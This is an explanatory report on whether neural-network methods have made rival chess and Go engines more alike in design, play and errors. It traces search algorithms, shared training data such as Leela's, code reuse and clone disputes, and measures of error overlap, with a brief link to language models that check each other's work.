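# Whether Learned Methods Make Competing AI Systems More Alike: Evidence from Chess, Go and Language Models

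## How game engines are built and three ways they can differ

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess or Go. Deep Blue, an IBM machine, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Programmers wrote Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand, such as how many pawns a rook is worth and how much to penalize an exposed king. Most of AlphaGo's knowledge of Go came from neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that a training procedure fits to examples. Most strong engines in both games now rely on such networks.

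The change may have made competing programs play alike and make similar mistakes, because developers who used to write different rules may now run similar training procedures on similar data. The same worry applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots. People now use one model to check another's work, and a checker that makes the same mistakes will miss them. Games are a good place to begin because an engine has few parts and developers have been publishing descriptions of them for over seventy years.

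Nearly every engine has a search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation, which scores a position without looking further ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) credits this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, but Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) had already described much the same thing.

### One position, two kinds of search

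In 1987 the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed a chess problem to the players at a tournament in Brussels, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind in material but can force a win, starting with a knight check on the square f6. Two moves later White lets Black capture that knight. In a corrected version of the problem, White gives checkmate on move 15. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the problem to two engines, Stockfish 14 and Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Leela is an open project that set out to reproduce DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero.

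Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, a shortcut for an older procedure called minimax. In Shannon's illustration of minimax, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions from White's side. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, which makes White's three moves worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Alpha-beta search reaches the same choice while scoring fewer positions. If the engine has already found a move that guarantees +1, and the first reply it examines to a second move scores −7, it can reject the second move immediately, because the remaining replies could only lower that move's value.

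Alpha-beta greatly reduces the number of positions an engine has to search. With B legal moves in each position and a look-ahead of D half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one player), a full search visits B^D positions. *DeepChess* (2017), a paper on an early neural chess program, gives the figure for alpha-beta as B^(D/2). Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. Looking six half-moves ahead would then mean visiting 729 million positions in a full search and 27,000 with alpha-beta, provided the engine tries good moves first.

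Engines sort their moves, and Stockfish searches the moves late in the list less deeply. On Plaskett's problem, after 77 seconds and at a nominal depth of 30 half-moves, Stockfish scored White as 2.84 pawns behind and did not have the knight check among its five best moves. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it ranked the check first and scored White as 3.99 pawns ahead. Maharaj and colleagues think Stockfish probably placed the sacrifice near the end of its list, because other moves leave White with more material, and so searched it to less than the nominal depth.

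Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on the moves that have scored best so far. Early versions judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won. AlphaZero and Leela use a network instead. Each pass starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average score of the positions already examined after that move, P is the network's advance estimate of how likely the move is to be best, n is the number of earlier visits to the move, N is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position, and C sets the weight on exploration. A move with a low P gets few visits unless its early results are good. In the end the engine plays the most-visited move.

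On the corrected problem, Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate. Its network gave the knight check a prior of 7.4 percent and a knight capture on e3 15.8 percent, and 92.5 percent of the search went to positions after the capture. Once the researchers played the check for it, Leela found the mate within 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed around 500 million. In this one position, the two searches missed the same move for different reasons, though both engines have changed a good deal since 2021.

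The searches also combine scores differently. Alpha-beta passes a single score up to the root, while Monte Carlo tree search averages many. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argued that averaging suits neural networks because their occasional scoring errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta carries the worst of them to the root. AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million and lost none of the 100 games in their match. Until then, no alpha-beta program with a neural network had matched the strength of programs with faster, hand-written evaluations, but one did within three years.

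### What the evaluation contains

Shannon's sample formula is still the easiest introduction to hand-written evaluation. It adds up each side's material, with a queen worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It then subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a knight ahead but has one more isolated pawn than Black and five fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The formula is only reliable in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side appears to be nine points ahead, so engines play out the captures before scoring the position.

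Stockfish in 2016 had a much longer formula of the same type. Silver and colleagues list its features, which include separate piece values for the middlegame and endgame, bonuses for particular pieces on particular squares, pawn structure, king safety, mobility, trapped pieces and a bonus for having both bishops. The program multiplied each feature by its weight and added up the results. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Such an evaluation is still hand-written even if a computer tuned every weight, because people chose the features.

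A learned evaluation replaces that list. NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", is the version used in alpha-beta engines. Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess, and other programmers adapted it for Stockfish in 2020. Its inputs are facts of the form "my king is on this square and an enemy rook is on that one". According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from the Chessprogramming wiki, the first Stockfish version had 41,024 such inputs for each king. The network turns them into 256 running totals per king, and three more small layers reduce the totals to one score.

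The speed comes from those running totals. When a knight moves, for each king one input switches off and another switches on, so the engine subtracts one set of 256 numbers and adds another. It needs to recompute the large first layer only when a king moves. The network still roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second, but the engine became stronger.

The first networks were trained to predict the score that Stockfish gave a position after a moderately deep search with its hand-written evaluation. Networks later replaced that evaluation, which the Stockfish developers deleted entirely in version 16.1.

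AlphaZero's network had no such teacher. It learned through self-play, that is, from games the system played against itself. Training began with random weights. The program played both sides of a game, using its search to pick each move, and kept the final result z (+1, 0 or −1) together with the share of visits π that the search had given each move. The training procedure then adjusted the weights to reduce

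(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where v is the result the network predicted and p its probabilities for the moves. The network thus learned to predict who would win and which moves a search would prefer. The improved network made the next games better, and they in turn became training material. In chess this took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of Google's specialised processors.

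AlphaZero relies more on learning than an NNUE engine does. Its developers gave it the rules, the layout of the board and very little else. An NNUE engine's search still uses many rules that people wrote, and people also choose the network's inputs. For version 18, for example, the Stockfish team added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, an idea familiar to anyone who has written an evaluation by hand.

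### Method, behaviour and errors

Two engines can therefore be alike in one way and different in another, so this report distinguishes three kinds of diversity. Method diversity is how much systems differ in design, code, training data and training procedure. Behavioural diversity is how often they give different outputs on the same inputs. For engines, it is usually measured by move agreement, the percentage of test positions in which both choose the same move. Error diversity is the extent to which systems fail on different inputs, or in different ways on the same input.

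Two engines' methods can differ in one respect and be similar in another. Stockfish and Leela search in quite different ways, yet the Stockfish team now trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. The two engines therefore look much more diverse when compared by search algorithm than by source of training data.

Different methods can also produce identical behaviour. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which put a list in order by different steps. They always return the same result, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

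Conversely, two versions of Stockfish shared nearly all their code but sometimes chose different moves. In August 2020 the program contained both its hand-written evaluation and the new network, with the same search around them and a setting to switch between the two. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a match of 60,000 fast games in which the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It could not have won almost three times as often as it lost if the two versions had always picked the same moves.

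A small change to a program can also make it fail where similar programs don't. Stockfish 16.1 added a second, smaller network to quickly evaluate positions that are easily decided. The Stockfish team removed it in version 19, which made the engine stronger in positions where the small network had underperformed. An engine with both networks and one with only the large network would use very similar methods but make mistakes in different positions.

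Leela and Stockfish both failed to solve Plaskett's problem, but they preferred different moves. Leela gave its best score to promoting a pawn to a rook. Stockfish, on the slightly different original version, scored another promotion of the same pawn just above the rook. A count of matching moves would record a disagreement, even though marking the answers right or wrong would give both engines the same result.

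### Why raw agreement misleads

Two good systems will agree much of the time simply because both are right. Suppose two systems each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, so they will match on about 82 percent. If each were right 99 percent of the time, they would match on about 98 percent, even though their errors would still be independent.

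Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues took the formula from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two systems agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A kappa of 0 means the systems agree as often as this formula predicts, 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different items.

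Now let the two systems miss 100 questions each as before, but let 60 of those misses fall on the same questions.

| Questions out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only the first right | 90 | 40 |
| Only the second right | 90 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Agreement | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Raw agreement has risen by only ten percentage points, but there are now six times as many questions on which neither system could correct the other.

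The measure has limits. Its maximum value falls when the two systems' accuracies differ. If one system misses 50 questions and the other misses the same 50 and 150 more, their errors overlap as much as possible, but kappa is only about 0.35. It also doesn't account for which wrong answer each system gave. Finally, some questions are so hard or badly worded that even systems with nothing in common would both miss them.

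Subject to those cautions, kappa can detect similarity that a description of the designs would miss. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image-recognition networks, and the highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different design families and have 121 and 18 layers. They were surprised that the networks agreed with each other more than people do. However, all sixteen had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the result cannot separate the effect of learning itself from the effect of sharing data.

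In most chess positions nobody knows the correct move, and several moves may be equally good, so move agreement between engines is usually not corrected for their accuracy. If agreement rose as neural networks spread among chess developers, some of the rise might be due to greater strength, since stronger engines should more often find the best move where there is only one.

### What would count as an answer

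The question is whether replacing hand-written knowledge with learned knowledge made competing systems more alike in their methods, behaviour or errors. The cleanest test would take several rival engines with hand-written evaluations and several with learned ones, all of about the same strength, run them on the same positions, and compare the agreement within each group. Higher agreement among the learned engines, beyond what their accuracy explains, would be evidence for convergence. Researchers would also have to rule out other things developers came to share over the same years, such as open-source code, public training data and faster hardware, before attributing the convergence to learning.

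No single kind of evidence covers methods, play and mistakes. Records of what developers built show which methods they used, but not how the programs play. Tests of finished engines measure play and mistakes, but the engines differ in too many ways for these tests to identify a cause. Controlled experiments can change one ingredient at a time, but usually in systems much smaller than the ones people use. The answer may also differ between the three measures. For example, developers could all settle on one method and still produce programs that make different mistakes.

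## What chess programmers built before and after neural networks

Most chess programmers had settled on one kind of search by the early 1970s, more than forty years before neural networks reached the top engines. The field was therefore already fairly uniform, and that is the baseline for judging whether learning made engines more alike.

### The shared search of the hand-written era

Shannon's 1950 paper proposed two ways to keep the search small enough to finish. His Type A program follows every legal move to a fixed depth. His Type B program uses chess knowledge to pick a few promising moves and searches only those, much as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred Type B but described only Type A in detail.

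In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Ensmenger (2011) traces how Type A became the dominant approach. Alex Bernstein, a programmer at IBM, tried the selective Type B approach in the 1950s. After Chess 4.0, an alpha-beta program, won an early computer championship in the 1970s, programmers almost completely gave up on Type B. Minimax was easy to program, and in 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a whole chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory. Minimax also worked despite mistakes in the code, and its parts were separate enough that a hobbyist could change one without breaking the rest. Above all, it played better on every faster computer, so its users could show progress at each year's tournament.

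Ensmenger complains that methods suited to winning chess tournaments drew researchers away from more general problems in artificial intelligence. He did not measure how similar the programs were, but the process he describes does not require machine learning. Competitors copy the winning method, which tends to be the one that gains most from newer hardware.

Later refinements spread in the same way. In one of them, the null-move heuristic, the engine skips its turn in the search. If its position is still very good after the opponent moves twice in a row, the engine stops examining that line. Nearly every strong engine came to use this heuristic and to search unpromising moves less deeply. These shortcuts made the search selective again, so a modern alpha-beta engine is closer to Shannon's Type B than the winners of the 1970s were.

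Programmers borrowed code as well as ideas. Robert Hyatt's Crafty and Fabien Letouzey's Fruit were strong engines with public source code, and many programmers studied them. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association, which runs the official world championship, concluded that Vasik Rajlich had copied from both in writing Rybka, and it took away Rybka's four world titles. Rajlich denied this. He also said that the anonymous programmers who released the engine Ippolit in 2009 had made it by reverse-engineering Rybka. Other engines, including Houdini, later drew on Ippolit.

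Houdini later drew on Stockfish. In a TalkChess thread that began with Corbit's *Dangerous turn* (2020), Madeleine Birchfield, a regular on the forum, called both Houdini and another engine, Fire, Stockfish clones. The news site Chessdom lists Houdini as Stockfish's opponent in two finals, in 2016 and 2018, of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition that has run since 2010 and that many people treat as the real world championship. If Birchfield's description fits the versions that played, both finals were between closely related engines, before any neural network had reached a TCEC final.

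Authors differed most in how they wrote the evaluation. Ensmenger points out that it was the only part of a minimax program that required much knowledge of chess, and that it offered endless room for tinkering. In the thread Corbit started, an engine author who posts as xr_a_y admitted that parts of his and others' engines were almost copied, often from Stockfish, but added that "at the end they all play different". Even so, several authors tuned their hand-written evaluation terms on the same labelled positions from the engine Zurichess. Daniel Shawul, another engine author, believed that Stockfish had scored those positions, while xr_a_y replied that the labels were the results of Zurichess's own games.

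### Leela and its relatives

AlphaZero gave engine authors a second design to copy. DeepMind did not release the program, so the volunteers behind Leela worked from the published description. *Beyond Stockfish and Leela* (Hartmann, 2025), a set of slides on the engines available to chess players, names Gary Linscott, a leading Stockfish developer, as one of the people who started the project. The first version of Leela combined code from a Go engine, also called Leela, with Stockfish's routines for handling the chessboard. The team then rewrote the program from scratch.

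Leela had played its first TCEC final by February 2019 and went on to win two seasons. The leading engines now had very different designs. Stockfish ran a hand-written evaluation on ordinary processors, while Leela ran a large network on graphics cards and used Monte Carlo tree search.

Other network engines soon appeared, but several were closely related to Leela. TCEC required a network engine to be unique in at least two of three parts: the code that trained the network, the network with its weights, and the program that ran it. In March 2019, in *Will TCEC need to rewrite their rules?*, Kappe applied this rule to AllieStein, which paired an engine called Allie with a network called Stein. Allie used an important piece of Leela's code, and Stein's developers had apparently used Leela's training code and some of its data. Kappe, who trained networks himself, thought one could argue that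 AllieStein was unique in none of the three parts. A participant in the same thread quoted the official world championship's looser rule, which let entrants include other people's code and data if they had the legal right to and named the source.

Six months later a Leela developer who posts as crem made the case against AllieStein in the forum thread *My failed attempt to change TCEC NN clone rules* (2019). He wrote that Allie's author had written none of its neural network code. He estimated that 90 percent of the code changes that had strengthened Leela over the past year were in that part, so anyone who reused it got the same gains without doing the work. "Competing with such projects means competing with yourself," he wrote. Kappe answered that every neural network engine, including Leela, took its basic layout from AlphaZero, and that machine-learning researchers treat separately trained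 networks as different models. Crem conceded that Leela's own network was a clone of AlphaZero's or close to one.

Christopher Whittington, an experienced chess programmer, explained in that thread why so few people started afresh. He had a working network engine with its own inputs, weights and search, but had not released it. He said one person could not write network code that ran as fast as Leela's and keep up as the hardware changed. This pressure towards similarity differs from the one Ensmenger describes. A hobbyist could write a respectable minimax program alone, but a fast network engine took a team, and it was easier to build on that team's code.

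### NNUE reaches everyone

The type of network that spread furthest came from shogi. The Chessprogramming wiki's *NNUE* traces the network's inputs to Bonanza, a shogi engine by Kunihito Hoki that valued each piece by its own square and the king's square. Yu Nasu built on that idea to design his network, and the Stockfish team added a network of that type to its chess engine on August 6, 2020.

TCEC's nineteenth season began the same month. In *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that he had wondered whether making Stockfish think like a neural network would weaken its attack. In his own test matches the new version was extremely strong, and to his surprise it defended better than the old one. In the first game of the final, against Leela, Stockfish advanced a rook's pawn in a way Sadler considered typical of neural networks. At that stage,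 however, Stockfish's network had learned from Stockfish's scores, not Leela's. Later in the match, in a King's Gambit where White had given up a piece, Stockfish evaluated White as 1.55 pawns behind, while Leela evaluated the position as nearly level. The pawn advance suggests the engines had become more alike and the King's Gambit suggests they still differed, but such impressions cannot settle how alike they were.

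When the next season's top division began at the end of 2020, all eight engines used neural networks. Four were alpha-beta engines with NNUE: Stockfish, KomodoDragon, Ethereal and rofChade. In *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, Haworth and Hernandez (2021) welcomed the gain in strength, especially Komodo's, but warned of "a loss of engine identity" if many NNUE engines came to differ only in their training data. They wondered whether the organisers should give separate prizes to engines without NNUE.

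Networks were also easier to copy than hand-written evaluations. An author who copied one term from another engine's evaluation usually gained little, because that term was tuned to fit the other terms around it. A network file contains the whole evaluation, so once an engine had the code to run Stockfish's type of network, its author could load Stockfish's file and get nearly all the benefit at once. Several authors tried this in the summer of 2020.

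TCEC responded with guidelines, which Birchfield (2021) quotes in *TCEC has removed its NNUE Guidelines*. Entrants could treat the NNUE code as a shared library, and the organisers encouraged them to modify it, but all the training data was supposed to come from the engine's own search or evaluation. Dann Corbit objected that there is nothing wrong with learning from published data. Birchfield complained of a double standard, since TCEC accepted AllieStein, whose network had learned from Leela's data. She also argued in *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training* that the guidelines were not binding, because the full rules for the coming season did not mention originality. In another thread, *NNUE*, an engine author asked how anyone could prove where a network's training data came from.

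Programmers who made their own training data ended up with weaker networks. A participant in the June 2021 thread *will Tcec allow Stockfish with a Leela net to play?* wrote that the developers of RubiChess and Igel had worked hard to train networks on their own engines' evaluations, but that neither had come close to the strength of a network Sergio Vieri had trained with Stockfish, which the engine Fire included.

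The best-known dispute of the period began in 2021, when the German company ChessBase started selling Fat Fritz 2, which was Stockfish with a different network and few other changes. Its predecessor had used Leela's engine with new weights, so the product line had moved from one family of engines to the other. Stockfish's licence lets anyone sell a modified version if they pass on the source code and the same freedoms. The Stockfish developers withdrew ChessBase's licence for repeated violations and sued in Munich to enforce the withdrawal, and the two sides settled in 2022. The case concerned ChessBase's compliance with the licence, so its outcome did not establish how different a network must be to make a new engine.

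### Leela as Stockfish's teacher

On June 14, 2021, Stockfish began using a network that its developers had trained on Leela Chess Zero's data. Leela's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced and welcomed the change. The project had published its data under an open licence so others could use it, and the two teams had already said they would work together on open engines, tools and data.

Under TCEC's guidelines, engines were still supposed to use their own data. The guidelines were gone from the rules by October 22, and Birchfield took this to mean that Stockfish could now use Leela's data. It may already have been doing so. The Stockfish version that beat Leela in that summer's final dates from July 13, a month after the switch. The two met again in six of the next seven finals, so in most of TCEC's title matches in those years, one engine had learned its evaluation from data the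 other had produced.

Hartmann says developers value this data because there are billions of positions, the quality is good, and people have found clever ways to filter it. Stockfish has come to depend on it more. According to the notes for Stockfish 19, from September 2026, the training set now runs to hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The team replaces each position's original score with Leela's, and the Stockfish network learns to predict Leela's score even for positions that came from other sources.

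Stockfish still differs from Leela. Its network has to be far smaller, because the engine examines over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. A small network can only roughly reproduce a large one. Stockfish's developers also choose the network's inputs. In version 19, they dropped some inputs for threatened pieces and added others for pairs of pawns. Stockfish's search also corrects the network's scores. The notes for Stockfish 18 mention a technique called correction history, which raises or lowers scores according to patterns the engine has met during the search. If Leela's network misjudges some type of position, Stockfish's network is likely to learn the same mistake, but the search may still correct for it.

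### What sixteen engines share

Hartmann's slides include a table of sixteen engines for ordinary processors that he tested in September 2025. All of them use networks, and for most he lists the source of the training data and the program used for training. The table below regroups his entries and keeps his question marks.

| Training data | Trained with bullet | Own training program | Other or unknown |
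|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Obsidian, Alexandria, Titan | Stockfish | |
| Part Leela, part own | | Torch | |
| Own | PlentyChess, Integral | Dragon, Caissa, Ethereal, Wasp, Patricia | Berserk (?), RubiChess (?) |
| Unknown | Reckless | | CS Tal |

All sixteen engines use a network. Among the 120 possible pairs, there are 15 in which both developers trained with bullet, a free library of training code. In 6 pairs both relied entirely on Leela's data, and in 3 they shared both the data and the library. Gaps in the table could change these counts. If Reckless turned out to use Leela's data, the last two would rise to 10 and 6. Hartmann also contradicts himself about Obsidian, listing bullet in the table and an original trainer on another slide.

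Sharing data was more common among the strongest engines. Of the six highest-rated engines Hartmann listed, three used Leela's data, Torch used it in part, and only PlentyChess definitely used its own. Of the other ten, eight used their own data, though Hartmann put question marks on two of them. The five engines with both their own data and their own training program all ranked eighth or lower. Good shared data may have made engines stronger, but ambitious developers may also be quicker to adopt what the leaders use.

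Jamie Whiting, who wrote bullet, said in a 2025 forum thread, *Using Neural Network or Syzygy tables*, that it was by far the most popular training library among the top 50 engines. He also said that anyone who copies another engine's network will be told to train a new one, and that the rating lists will not test the engine. Developers are expected to write their own code for running the network, though Whiting conceded that there are few distinct ways to do it. They still disagreed about whether they should also generate their own data. Because engine development is so communal, he thought there was "bound to be a high degree of convergence between top engines".

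Oliver Brausch, who wrote the older engine OliThink, asked whether the top engines could have become so strong without Whiting's training library, bullet. He said that Crafty, Fruit and Stockfish had not relied on anyone else's software. This overstates the older engines' independence, since Stockfish began as a continuation of another program, Glaurung. Whiting answered that bullet mainly saves time, and that without it there would be fifty slower training programs doing much the same job. Another engine author compared it to a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program. The comparison is fair to the library itself, because the developer still decides what the network sees, how large it is and what it learns from. It is less fair to the library's examples, which Whiting said many newcomers may copy word for word. Whiting added that the leading developers had recently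 begun to keep their training methods private. That may preserve some variety, but it also makes a table like Hartmann's harder to check.

Hartmann thinks that new ideas for NNUE designs have slowed down, that many developers use the same data and tools, and that Stockfish's advantage now comes from its search. Programmers of hand-written engines shared the outline of their search, and much of what made each engine different was its evaluation. If Hartmann is right, developers now build their evaluations in much the same way, and the fine tuning of the search accounts for more of the difference between engines, although they still use the search outline they inherited.

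### The competition in 2026

TCEC's latest completed season, its twenty-ninth, ended in April 2026. The table below shows the top division's standings from Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. The last column adds the data sources from Hartmann's slides, which describe engine versions from some months earlier.

| Engine | Points | Search | Training data in 2025 |
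|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 35 | Alpha-beta | Leela |
| Reckless | 34 | Alpha-beta | Unknown |
| Leela | 31 | Monte Carlo tree search | Own self-play |
| PlentyChess | 27 | Alpha-beta | Own |
| Torch | 27 | Alpha-beta | Part Leela, part own |
| Integral | 26 | Alpha-beta | Own |
| Obsidian | 23 | Alpha-beta | Leela |
| Berserk | 21 | Alpha-beta | Own (?) |

Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors first applied to enter their engine, Reckless, in a TCEC event in August 2024, and it finished 22nd. Less than two years later, it unexpectedly took Leela's place in the final, where Stockfish beat it 59–41.

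Newcomers have also caught up on the rating lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes a list for Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Reckless leads Stockfish 18 on that list by 8 points, within the margin of error, and the top eight engines are within 33 points of each other. A 33-point gap means the stronger engine should score about 55 percent. In a second variant with shuffled starting positions, Stockfish 18 is 7 points ahead of Reckless. CCRL was only just starting to test Stockfish 19. Hartmann's table does not include three of the top eight in Fischer Random (pawnocchio, Stormphrax and Viridithas), so his counts already leave out part of the leading group.

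There are now more strong engines but fewer kinds of engine. In the top division of 2020–21, half the engines were alpha-beta programs with NNUE, and the other half used larger networks on graphics cards. By 2026, Leela was the only engine of the second kind left in the division. Only three of the 55 engines on the Fischer Random list are listed with a graphics card: Leela, Stoofvlees and Allie. The methods used by the top engines therefore became more varied when Leela arrived and less varied again as NNUE spread. NNUE let programmers keep their existing alpha-beta search while getting most of the benefit of learning.

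The trend in data is less clear. PlentyChess and Integral, which Hartmann lists as using their own data, finished ahead of Obsidian, which used Leela's. They did much better than RubiChess and Igel had in 2021. Thomas Jahn, who wrote the engine Leorik, described in Whiting's thread how he started from a program that moved at random. He trained a network on the results of its games, used that network to guide the next set of games, and repeated this for about a dozen generations. He believed his data had become about as good as Leela's. With today's tools, one developer can apparently do on a small scale what once took a large volunteer project, so shared data is now more of a convenience than a necessity.

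Some of these choices may affect how the engines evaluate positions. Hartmann's first impression was that PlentyChess's scores were very different from those of Stockfish and Obsidian, but an impression is weaker evidence than the move-matching tests that researchers and hobbyists have run.

Patricia, by Adam Kulju, is a more deliberate exception. Its three networks were trained for aggressive play, and the Indian grandmaster Vidit Gujrathi wrote in 2025 that he hadn't seen any engine play like it. In Hartmann's tests, Patricia was the weakest of the sixteen, 459 points behind Stockfish, so it could expect to score less than 10 percent against Stockfish. Even so, Hartmann rated it above the last versions of Stockfish with a purely hand-written evaluation. Developers can use learning to make an engine more distinctive, but tournaments and rating lists reward only strength, and few have tried.

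## What Go programmers built before and after AlphaGo

Go programmers changed their basic design twice in about ten years, adopting Monte Carlo tree search from 2006 onwards and adding neural networks after AlphaGo. Chess programmers, by contrast, added neural networks to a search they had used since the 1970s.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players score mainly by surrounding territory, and White gets bonus points, called komi, because Black moves first.

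Methods that worked in chess did badly in Go. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), a Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 57. Positions were also harder to evaluate. Counting pieces gives a decent first estimate in chess, but in Go a player with less territory often has a better position elsewhere to compensate. The best hand-written evaluation functions judged positions about as well as a beginner.

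### Rules and patterns

GNU Go, a free program that volunteers developed over many years, shows how programmers coped without a good way to evaluate positions. According to its manual, the program first sorted the stones into connected strings, called worms. It looked ahead to see whether either side could capture each worm, stopping once the worm reached five liberties. It then joined worms that the opponent could not separate into larger units called dragons, estimated which dragons were weak, and looked ahead again to see whether those could survive.

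GNU Go considered moves only after that. Several modules proposed candidates, each with a reason, such as saving a worm or breaking into territory. The most important module compared the board with a library of patterns in all eight rotations and reflections. A pattern could include a condition, such as a certain group having enough liberties. A final routine valued each candidate, mainly by the territory it would gain, and used many extra rules for effects that were hard to express as territory. The program did a lot of local look-ahead but never searched the whole board.

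It is hard to tell how similar rival Go programs of this generation were. GNU Go's code and algorithms were public, but according to its introduction, most Go programs were not free software. Chess has a better baseline because engines such as Crafty and Fruit had public source code.

### Monte Carlo search before deep learning

In 2006 Go programmers began to make up for the missing evaluation function with playouts, the quick, partly random games that early Monte Carlo tree search used to judge positions. When the search reached a position not yet in memory, the program played the game out from there, added the result to the record of every move leading to that position, and stored the position.

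In a common version called UCT, the program follows the move with the highest value of

W/n + C · √(log N / n)

where W is the number of playouts won after that move, n is the number of playouts that tried it, N is the total for all moves in the position, and C sets the weight on exploration. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 playouts, another has won 5 of 10, and C is 0.5. The first scores about 0.71 and the second about 0.84, so the program tries the second move next, although its record is worse. The formula in AlphaZero and Leela has the same outline. It averages network scores instead of playout results and adds the network's advance estimate of each move.

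Gelly and Silver's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* describes two extensions to Monte-Carlo tree search that made their program MoGo the first to reach master level on a 9×9 board. One of them, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), credits a move with the result of every playout in which the player made it, even several turns later. This gives a rough score for the move after very few playouts.

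Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone was one of the first Monte Carlo programs. Yoji Ojima's commercial program Zen used the same kind of search, as did two open-source programs, the University of Alberta's Fuego and Petr Baudiš's Pachi. By 2012, *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* described Monte Carlo tree search as the common approach of all the strongest programs. The method had spread in about six years, several years before AlphaGo. Deep learning therefore cannot explain why Go programs use the same search method, just as it cannot explain why most chess programs use alpha-beta.

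These programs still differed in the knowledge they used to guide playouts and choose moves to try. Some of that knowledge was hand-written, but Coulom's Crazy Stone learned the value of its move patterns from records of strong players' games. Programs were therefore learning from data well before they used deep networks.

### AlphaGo and its copies

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two networks. DeepMind trained one on human games to suggest moves and the other on self-play games to predict the winner. The program averaged the second network's prediction with the results of playouts. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used one network for both tasks, without playouts or human games. DeepMind then applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi as AlphaZero.

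As in chess, other groups rebuilt DeepMind's program from its published description. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, and Leela Chess Zero's first code came from this Go project. Volunteers ran Leela Zero's self-play games on their own computers for years. Its networks were convolutional, so each layer computed new values for a point on the board from the points right around it. The networks began small and grew to 40 blocks, each a pair of these layers with a shortcut around them.

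Facebook's ELF OpenGo had 20 blocks, the same number as AlphaZero. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that Facebook used 2,000 graphics cards for about two weeks. The company released its code and network, and Leela Zero's volunteers added games played by ELF's stronger networks to their training data. Wu could also run ELF's network inside Leela Zero's engine, because the two nominally rival projects shared a design and their networks were interchangeable.

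A group of mostly Italian researchers built SAI, which started as a modified copy of Leela Zero. Its network estimates how the chance of winning changes with the komi, so the program can play for a larger margin rather than just a win. Its training games also came from volunteers. The team asks them to register an account so that it can trace anyone who uploads faulty data, which had sometimes happened to Leela Zero.

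Much less is known about the two leading Chinese programs. Fine Art comes from the technology company Tencent, and Wu describes Golaxy as the work of a Chinese research group. He had noticed that Golaxy seemed able to predict scores, but in 2019 he knew of no publication explaining how. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a project on a weakness that many Go programs share, reports that both programs use convolutional networks, as ELF, Leela Zero and SAI do. The developers of Fine Art and Golaxy have not published training data that outsiders could use to check how independent the programs are.

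### What KataGo changed

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo to see how much less computing power self-play training could use. He kept AlphaZero's general design, including its search formula and a final network of 20 blocks, and started from random play with no outside games. In 2019 KataGo surpassed ELF after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics cards. Wu estimated that this was equivalent to 1.4 years on one card, compared with about 74 years for ELF. AlphaZero's training was equivalent to about 41 years on one of Google's specialised processors.

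Much of the saving came from training the network to make extra predictions, called auxiliary predictions. KataGo's network learned to predict the final score, the owner of every point on the board and the opponent's next move, in addition to the two things AlphaZero's network predicted. If a player loses a game by misjudging one corner, the ownership record shows which points the network had wrong, which the result alone does not show.

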